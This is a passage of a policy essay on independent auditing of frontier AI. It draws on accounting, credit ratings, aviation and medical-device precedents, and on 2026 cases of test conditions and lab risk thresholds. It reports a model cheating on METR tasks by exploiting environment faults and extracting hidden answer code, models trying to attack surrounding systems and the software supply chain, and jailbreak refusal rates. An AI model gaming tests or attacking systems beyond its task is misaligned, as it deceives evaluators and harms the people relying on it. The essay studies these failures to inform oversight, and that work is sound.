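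Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037). Nobody paid them to approve the accounting, and they never had to meet or answer to the supposed client. The experiment may understate the bias in real audits, because the participants had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and several worried about how that reflected on them. But the cases were hypothetical, and the difference in how highly the two groups valued the companies' accounts was not statistically significant.

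Moore and colleagues then tested whether money caused the bias. They recruited 112 members of the public and divided them into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller of a fictional company each had an adviser. The advisers made public recommendations, then gave the researchers a private estimate of what the company was worth. A panel of professors had valued it at $14 million, and advisers earned a bonus if their private estimate came within $3 million of that figure. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million, so they remained biased even when accuracy paid better. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

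Whether advisers received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business from the client had no significant effect on their private estimates. That does not prove that pay is harmless, because each pay group had fewer than 20 advisers and the sums were small. In a third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee. Some never met their clients, while others sat beside them or spent a few minutes getting to know them. The advisers were biased overall, and closeness to the client had no significant effect on the bias. But a few minutes' conversation is a weak test of how sharing an office with a lab's staff for months affects an embedded evaluator.

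Moore and colleagues argue that harsher penalties will not remove a bias that people cannot see in themselves. In Gujarat, however, better incentives removed most of the false reports. Both can be true because the Gujarat auditors took measurements that another team could repeat, whereas the accountants judged cases with no clear answer. AI audits involve both measurement and judgement. The experiments suggest that re-checks and pay for accuracy would improve the measurements, but the judgements would remain at risk of bias as long as the evaluator regards the lab as its client.

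### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, although they believe the conflict of interest exists wherever a company hires its own auditor. The re-checks are the hardest part of the reform to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same standard procedure, so a large gap usually meant the audit was bad. A gap between two tests of an AI model may reflect an honest disagreement between evaluators. If an overseer still paid evaluators according to how closely they agreed with a second team, the evaluators would have a reason to copy that team's methods, including its blind spots.

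A second team could still run the same tasks on the same version of a model, or read the logs to confirm that the reported tests took place. This would catch invented results, but it would not show whether the evaluator had chosen good tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) that needs no second measurement. The overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. For AI, the overseer could give evaluators a model with a planted fault. Evaluators who reported it would show some skill and honesty, but only for the kinds of fault the overseer thought to plant.

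Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the same job. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked, and more of them wanted to join the new system than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery between SecureBio and Goodfire could assign biologists to analyse a model's internal workings. An overseer could draw lots only within each speciality, and only where it has more than one qualified evaluator.

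Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to guard their reputations more carefully in a small market, but they note that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest multi-year assignments where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. These would suit embedded evaluators, who have to learn a lab's internal systems, but would also give them more time to grow close to its staff.

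The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to voluntary AI audits. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions when the board, which could shut them down, began to receive accurate reports about them. Voluntary audits are not backed by that kind of power, so having auditors independently chosen and paid could make reports on AI models much more accurate without making the models much safer.

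## How other industries settled who writes the audit rules

The Gujarat reform took the choice of auditor away from polluting plants. Legislators elsewhere have seldom gone that far, even after large scandals. For company accounts, credit ratings, aircraft certification and medical devices, they mostly let companies keep choosing or employing their examiners but gave public bodies more power over those examiners.

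### Company accounts

Until 2002 the American accounting profession's own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the standards for auditing listed companies, and the large firms reviewed one another's work. A company's managers usually picked its auditor and could buy consulting from the same firm. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Within weeks Deloitte, a rival firm, completed a routine review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, disclosed that it had wrongly booked more than $3.8 billion of running costs as investments.

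Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, appoints the board's members and must approve its standards and budget. Most of the board's funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, which the SEC (2026) put at $306 million for the year. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee, a group of directors who may not take fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. This made auditors somewhat less dependent on the managers whose figures they check, but the company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

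In 2003 the new board adopted the profession's existing standards as a stopgap. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the AICPA's old standards on quality control inside audit firms were still in force 21 years later.

The PCAOB had trouble getting the rules it wrote itself right. Its first standard on internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, made auditors duplicate work. The board's inspectors concluded that these audits cost too much, so in 2007 the board introduced a lighter standard that let auditors concentrate on riskier areas. But the share of companies receiving an adverse opinion on their controls fell between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were overlooking weaknesses. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to look for this.

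In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) tested whether criticism in inspection reports changed auditors' behaviour. For each audit firm, they measured the share of inspected audits in which inspectors faulted the work on internal controls, and how often the firm gave clients adverse opinions afterwards. They compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected all firms in the same year. The predicted probability of an adverse opinion was 2.0% at a low fault rate (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% at a high one (the 90th).

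The criticised firms became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained material errors, which suggests that they were detecting real weaknesses rather than failing sound companies out of caution. Fees also rose at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, as one would expect if those firms were doing more work. Inspectors had criticised how auditors tested and weighed the evidence, never the opinions they reached, so a firm could not earn a better inspection report just by failing more clients.

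Every American auditor of listed companies is subject to inspection, so DeFond and Lennox had no uninspected group for comparison. Their result is good evidence that inspectors can improve audits, but it does not show that a public inspector does this better than a private one would. They also cite research finding that American audit firms lost no significant market share after a bad inspection report. The pressure on auditors came from their pay and promotion prospects, and from the PCAOB's power to punish them. A body that could only publish criticism of AI evaluators would lack that power, and a lab might be content with an evaluator criticised for leniency.

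### The accounting board in 2026

Brundage and colleagues chose the PCAOB as the main model for their "auditor of auditors", but the SEC and new leaders changed the board considerably in 2026. In January the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and appointed four of its five members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had worked for forty years at Ernst and Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects (SEC, 2026). In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent when Umesh (2026) described it in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

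The SEC also set up its own group to investigate violations of auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a possible sign that the SEC would replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC had announced no such plan. The PCAOB still has an enforcement division. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the board divided the division's staff into five units on 10 November, including the Super Intelligence Unit.

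The most relevant dispute for AI concerned a quality-control standard that the PCAOB adopted in 2024 to replace the AICPA's. It required audit firms with more than 100 listed clients to have at least one independent person evaluate the firm's conclusions about its own quality control. Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce objected. The board postponed the standard in August 2025. The SEC's chairman had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms, according to a Reuters report cited by Lynn (2026) in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*. On 9 September 2026 the board announced that it was dropping the requirement for an outside reviewer (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the change on 2 November, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

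Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis gave an unusual reason for removing the safeguard. The audit firm would choose, pay, evaluate and possibly dismiss the reviewer, so the reviewer might protect that relationship instead of challenging the firm. A real safeguard would need someone independent to control the reviewer's appointment, pay and removal, which he considered difficult to arrange for private firms. Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the board's investor advisory group, had written to the board in July that some independent challenge was critical and that the board's cost estimate was too high. George Botic, the only board member who had served under the previous leadership, voted for the package but doubted that the cost was significant for the five largest firms.

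Logothetis's description of the reviewer also fits an embedded evaluator whom a lab chooses and can dismiss. He concluded that such a reviewer was not worth requiring, but his argument equally supports having someone independent appoint the reviewer. A statute can provide for this, as it does at the PCAOB, where audit firms neither appoint nor pay the inspectors.

The board also wants its inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients deserve scrutiny. Logothetis called this change his first priority in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Those assessments may make the firms' work look better than it is. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that staff can often predict which audits their firm will inspect, and put more effort into them. A supervisor who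 relied on a lab's internal safety reviews would face the same risk of seeing mainly the work that staff expected to be checked.

A single government agency changed the PCAOB's leadership and budget within nine days. Brundage and colleagues anticipated this danger for an AI oversight body, and suggest that several governments appoint and remove its board members, that its money come from several sources, and that many of its seats go to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest that a second auditor with the same access repeat some audits. Governments could still weaken the body if they all agreed to, but a change of administration in one country would not be enough.

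### Credit ratings

Rating agencies write their own criteria for grading bonds. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the grades by subscription. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for rating the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to isolate the effect of who pays, using Moody's ratings as a benchmark to account for changes in the bonds themselves.

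Before S&P switched to charging bond issuers for ratings, it graded the same corporate bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The increase reduced the interest a company paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

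Comparing two agencies' ratings cannot prove which was more accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. But if S&P was only correcting for that, there is no obvious reason why it would have done so only where the conflict of interest was greatest. The effect was also small. An evaluator paid by a lab may therefore shift a close verdict without inventing results, and someone who reads only that report has no way to notice.

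Investors can bias ratings too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings favoured their investor clients' interests, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, prefers ratings paid for by issuers. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, which is evidence that the agencies ranked them roughly correctly. But an agency can rank every security correctly and still rate them all too generously, and for AI models the pass mark matters more than the ranking.

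After the crisis, the US Senate voted to let a public board assign a rating agency to each new structured security, such as a bundle of mortgages. The plan resembled the Gujarat system, but the final Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 replaced it with a study, and the SEC never introduced assignment. The Act also created an SEC office that examines every registered agency once a year, but the SEC still may not regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The European Union went further in 2013 by requiring issuers of structured securities to hire at least two agencies, which is similar to the remedy in Bolton and colleagues' model.

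Greater legal exposure did not make credit ratings more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the Act, agencies rated corporate bonds lower and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. An agency that fears punishment for generous ratings can protect itself by rating too low. PCAOB inspectors avoided this problem by judging the audit work instead of its conclusion, and an overseer of AI evaluators could do the same.

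### Boeing employees acting for the government

In American aviation, a public agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the safety rules and issues the certificates, but manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. The FAA has delegated work to industry for decades. By the time it certified the 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing selected and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA supervised them as a group. These employees could approve work for the government while depending on Boeing for their pay and careers.

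The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. The House transportation committee published further evidence in September 2020. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported potential undue pressure. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds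 to respond to unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

The public rules themselves let Boeing certify the MAX as a modification of a design that the FAA had first approved in the 1960s. The joint review found that this process did not adequately cover how the changes interacted with the rest of the aircraft. An AI standard that required tests only of what had changed since the previous model could miss problems in the same way.

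Another official review, by a committee the transportation secretary had appointed, defended delegation in January 2020 and recommended improving it. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, had told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation, but a law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals whom a manufacturer appoints to act on the agency's behalf, and bars managers from interfering with their work. In 2024 an expert panel required by that law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, because managers could still influence pay and layoffs.

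Embedded AI evaluators have an advantage over Boeing's engineers because they work for an outside organisation. But the FAA's trouble began with a lack of information, which outside employment does not solve. Even fully independent evaluators can approve a dangerous model if the lab gives them only part of the evidence.

### Medical devices and the PIP implants

The European Union's rules for medical devices combine public criteria with private examiners. Legislators set the safety requirements, standards bodies that are largely private fill in the technical detail, and organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier devices. National authorities approve the notified bodies, but each manufacturer chooses and pays its own, which can be in any member state.

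Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The implants ruptured more often than other makes.

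TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested, according to the facts before the European Court of Justice in a German patient's case. Delivery notes and invoices might have revealed how little approved gel PIP was buying. In 2017 the court ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits, test devices or look at business records. They had to investigate only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have met the public rules and still missed the fraud, because legislators had defined what counted as a safe implant without generally requiring notified bodies to test the implants.

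The EU tightened the system in 2013 and then replaced it with a regulation that has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples. National and European officials jointly examine the notified bodies. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, but they may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and they must tell a new one about any earlier refusal or withdrawn application. This disclosure helps address opinion shopping, in which a manufacturer hides an unfavourable report and tries another body. An AI standard could copy the rule with little difficulty.

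The reform also delayed certificates for manufacturers, because many notified bodies did not qualify under the stricter rules in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older medical devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 because it feared shortages. Frontier AI has far fewer examiners, so strict accreditation without time and money to train them could leave labs waiting for the two or three evaluators that qualify.

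### Private standards that worked and public ones that did not

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is probably the best example of private safety testing that worked. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, started it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by new electric lighting. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and let products that passed carry its mark, decades before the United States had a federal consumer safety agency. Its standards now cover many everyday goods, and Brookings (2016) uses the example of a microwave oven in a student's room to show how private bodies in effect make public policy with little public participation or scrutiny.

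In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared a public and a private standard in each of four areas: grain elevators, wood stoves, aviation fire safety and gas space heaters. He rejected the common belief that private standards are too lenient and public ones too strict. According to Brown University's summary of the book, some of the private standards were surprisingly strict, while government was better at collecting evidence from real accidents and paying for research. For AI, this supports letting private experts draft tests while a public body gathers incident reports from every lab.

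Private standards for consumer goods were much less successful as a whole. A commission appointed by President Lyndon Johnson held hearings from 1968 to 1970 on household hazards and the voluntary standards meant to prevent them, as *Governing Safety* recounts. The commission judged these standards chronically inadequate, both in what they covered and in how much risk they allowed, and Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. UL's success therefore seems to depend on more than private expertise. Its founding insurers lost money whenever it passed a dangerous product, and fires were common enough to expose a bad standard quickly. An industry body made up of AI labs would have neither advantage, since its members gain from passing a model and the worst accidents may be too rare to learn from.

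Audit rules written by governments can fail even when they are neither outdated nor captured by industry. In 2021 New York City required audits of AI tools used in hiring, but the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. An audit that leaves out too much can give empty reassurance, whether a legislature set its scope or a company negotiated it.

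### How far the precedents fit frontier AI

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit systems, mostly American, including those for aircraft, company accounts and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were poorly understood, outsiders could suffer serious harm, and the industry had few firms. Because frontier AI has all these features, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. They would let private auditors under public supervision examine a lab's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

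This pattern shows what governments have tended to do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether it worked. They class aviation among the systems where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, yet the FAA knew too little about MCAS. Formal public responsibility is a weak safeguard if the agency lacks the staff and information to question the company's answers.

The older systems also examine things that change more slowly than AI models. Annual accounts describe a year that has ended, and a manufacturer must seek approval for a significant change to an implant or an aircraft, whereas a lab can alter a model's safeguards in an afternoon. Some accountants have begun to adapt. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the AICPA now offers AI assurance with AIUC, the organisation behind a certificate for AI agents, with new technical tests every quarter. Avani Desai's firm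 sells such assurance, so she has an interest in its growth, but she also warns that an evaluator who helped design a lab's controls should not be trusted to judge them without scrutiny. Enron's payments to Andersen for services beyond the audit raised a similar concern.

Certification before sale suits aircraft and implants because they pose little danger to the public until someone uses them. Frontier models can do harm earlier, as in the Hugging Face breach, so an examiner would have to start while the lab is still developing them. The closest precedent is the FAA's oversight of Boeing during the design of the MAX.

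The small number of labs also makes it harder to check the auditors. DeFond and Lennox could detect the effect of inspections because many audit firms examined thousands of companies. With only a handful of labs and evaluators, one lenient evaluator would not stand out in the statistics. An overseer would have to repeat individual audits to find that evaluator, and would need the labs' full cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

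## How test conditions and pass marks change an AI safety result

An overseer who repeats an AI audit under different test conditions may get a different result. These conditions include what counts as a success, which software connects the model to the test and whether the developer's safeguards stay on. Whoever writes the audit terms can set these conditions and the pass mark.

### Three scores for one model

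METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. A horizon of ten hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, not that the model works for ten hours.

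In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate of over 270 hours was far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

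How to count cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. It should count as failure in a measure of how much work the model can do within the rules. Successful cheating is also evidence of what the model could do if it ignored the rules, though finding a test's hidden answers is a different skill from completing a long research project.

If a standard set the limit at 24 hours (an invented figure), GPT-5.6 Sol would pass by METR's usual method and fail by the other two. It would fail by all three if the standard applied the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval, which was 40 hours even by the usual method. If the standard gave only the number 24, the evaluator or the lab could decide the verdict by choosing how to count.

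A written rule on cheating would still leave room for judgement. Evaluators have to detect cheating before they can classify it, and METR believes that the prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator whose own measurement is doubtful may rely more on the lab's evidence for its conclusion.

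### Two ways of connecting a model to a test

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, tests how well a model learns without instructions. Although it is not a safety test, it shows how much the software around a model can affect a result. This software, called a harness, presents each game to the model, passes on the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

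ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. It scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories. These were its best scores at any level of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, the first score was the same and the second was 98.6%. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so the harness mattered more than reasoning effort.

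OpenAI had disputed the standard conditions before Astra's release. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of a long game. When they changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They recommended comparing models with the settings used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but Astra's results suggest that the company's engineers were right about why their models did badly, and a lab can contribute this kind of technical knowledge to a standard.

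ARC Prize kept its standard harness because it compares every company's models under equal conditions. It now publishes both scores with clear labels, since the second harness shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9%, and despite the labels, many people compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

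When a test measures dangerous abilities, a lower score is more reassuring, so a lab benefits from a weak harness, which lowers the score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, calls for the strongest settings and the best available harness in such tests. OpenAI also treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and can relax them. A common standard could require labs to report results from both a shared harness and the strongest known one, and could apply the pass mark to the higher score.

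### Testing the model or the product

Frontier models usually reach customers with filters that block dangerous behaviour. UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills with these filters switched off and with internet access, to find out what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Such results describe the model itself, and a customer using the finished product may be unable to get the same behaviour. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution launched a scheme that instead tests finished applications such as chatbots, so its results include the effects of the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

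A dangerous model can be part of an acceptable product if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low.

Whether 91.5% is enough depends partly on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, so the actual risk could be much lower. The test's format also matters. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in a 13 November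 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A test of the finished product could therefore have missed the danger.

Even tests of models without their usual safeguards can give conflicting impressions. After the breach, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

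The two tests covered different situations, so both results may be right. But a standard that required only one of the tests would have given a misleading picture of whether Astra was safer than its predecessors. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### The labs' own danger levels

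OpenAI and Anthropic each define levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and "Critical" for those that could create unprecedented risks of such harm. It applies both levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the two companies' levels for these weapons.

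| Level | What the model could do | What the lab has said it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Help someone with basic training create a known threat | Add security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security |
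| OpenAI Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace scarce expertise that a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Extend protections at least as strong as those for known weapons to more uses, and advise policymakers |

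The two levels are similar, but a model could reach one and not the other. If it greatly helped experts but could not replace them, it might be Critical at OpenAI and still fall below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI would have to stop developing the model unless the company had already specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic would only have to maintain its existing protections. Anthropic does not promise to stop even if a model crosses that threshold. It recommends that the whole industry make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse such a model, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

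Each company also decides whether its own model has reached a level. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They share the assessment with the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but need approval from both only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers already create similar risks. Both companies may consult outsiders but don't let them make the decision.

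OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking skills had reached that level, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Earlier that summer it had also stopped some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

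These delays show that a lab's own levels can restrain it, even when that means a real sacrifice. But OpenAI had defined the level, decided when Astra reached it, chosen the safeguards and judged that they worked. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Eleven days after first suspecting that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

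A Critical rating does not prevent OpenAI from selling a model. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. But it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

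Labs can also redefine their thresholds as their models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote its policy that month and revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July. In May it changed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic published each change, and all of them may be honest improvements, but outsiders cannot easily tell an improved definition from one that a lab has changed to keep its next model below the threshold.

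### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company could keep the risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic (2026) removed the pledge in the version it released on 24 February 2026.

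Anthropic argued that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would fall behind and be less able to do safety research. It still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic does not yet match them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

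In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected that Anthropic had replaced firm commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable, though he preferred an open change to silently breaking a promise. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. People who had relied on the policy when judging Anthropic had no way to enforce it.

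OpenAI has a similar escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This means weak terms at one lab can lead another to weaken its own. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is plausible, but it is also an argument against letting each lab set its own pass mark, since a lab that paused would lose less ground to competitors under a common rule.

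### Whether the science is ready for a common standard

Anthropic has tried fixing tests in advance and found it impractical. In October 2024 it stopped relying on prespecified evaluations because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped detailed rules about how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities. In its 2026 policy it still could not say in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. METR also supports experimenting with outside evaluations before formalizing the relationship. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard written that spring around the time horizon would have required a figure in June that METR itself did not trust.

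The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they have selected. It calls for common arrangements, including accreditation and independent funding for evaluators. Anthropic partly agrees. It says developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

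In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, so they could have underestimated the model's abilities. It thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. A shared checklist of minimum test conditions could have caught the omission before the tests began.

A standard can require evaluators to report which harness they used, which safeguards were on, how they counted cheating by the model and how uncertain the result is, without waiting for the science of testing to mature. METR and ARC Prize already disclosed much of this in 2026. Prescribing the tests themselves or a numerical limit is harder, and a bad choice could do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. But if nobody can yet reduce safety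 to a number, the verdict depends on judgement, and immature tests are no reason to leave that judgement to the company that wants to release the model.

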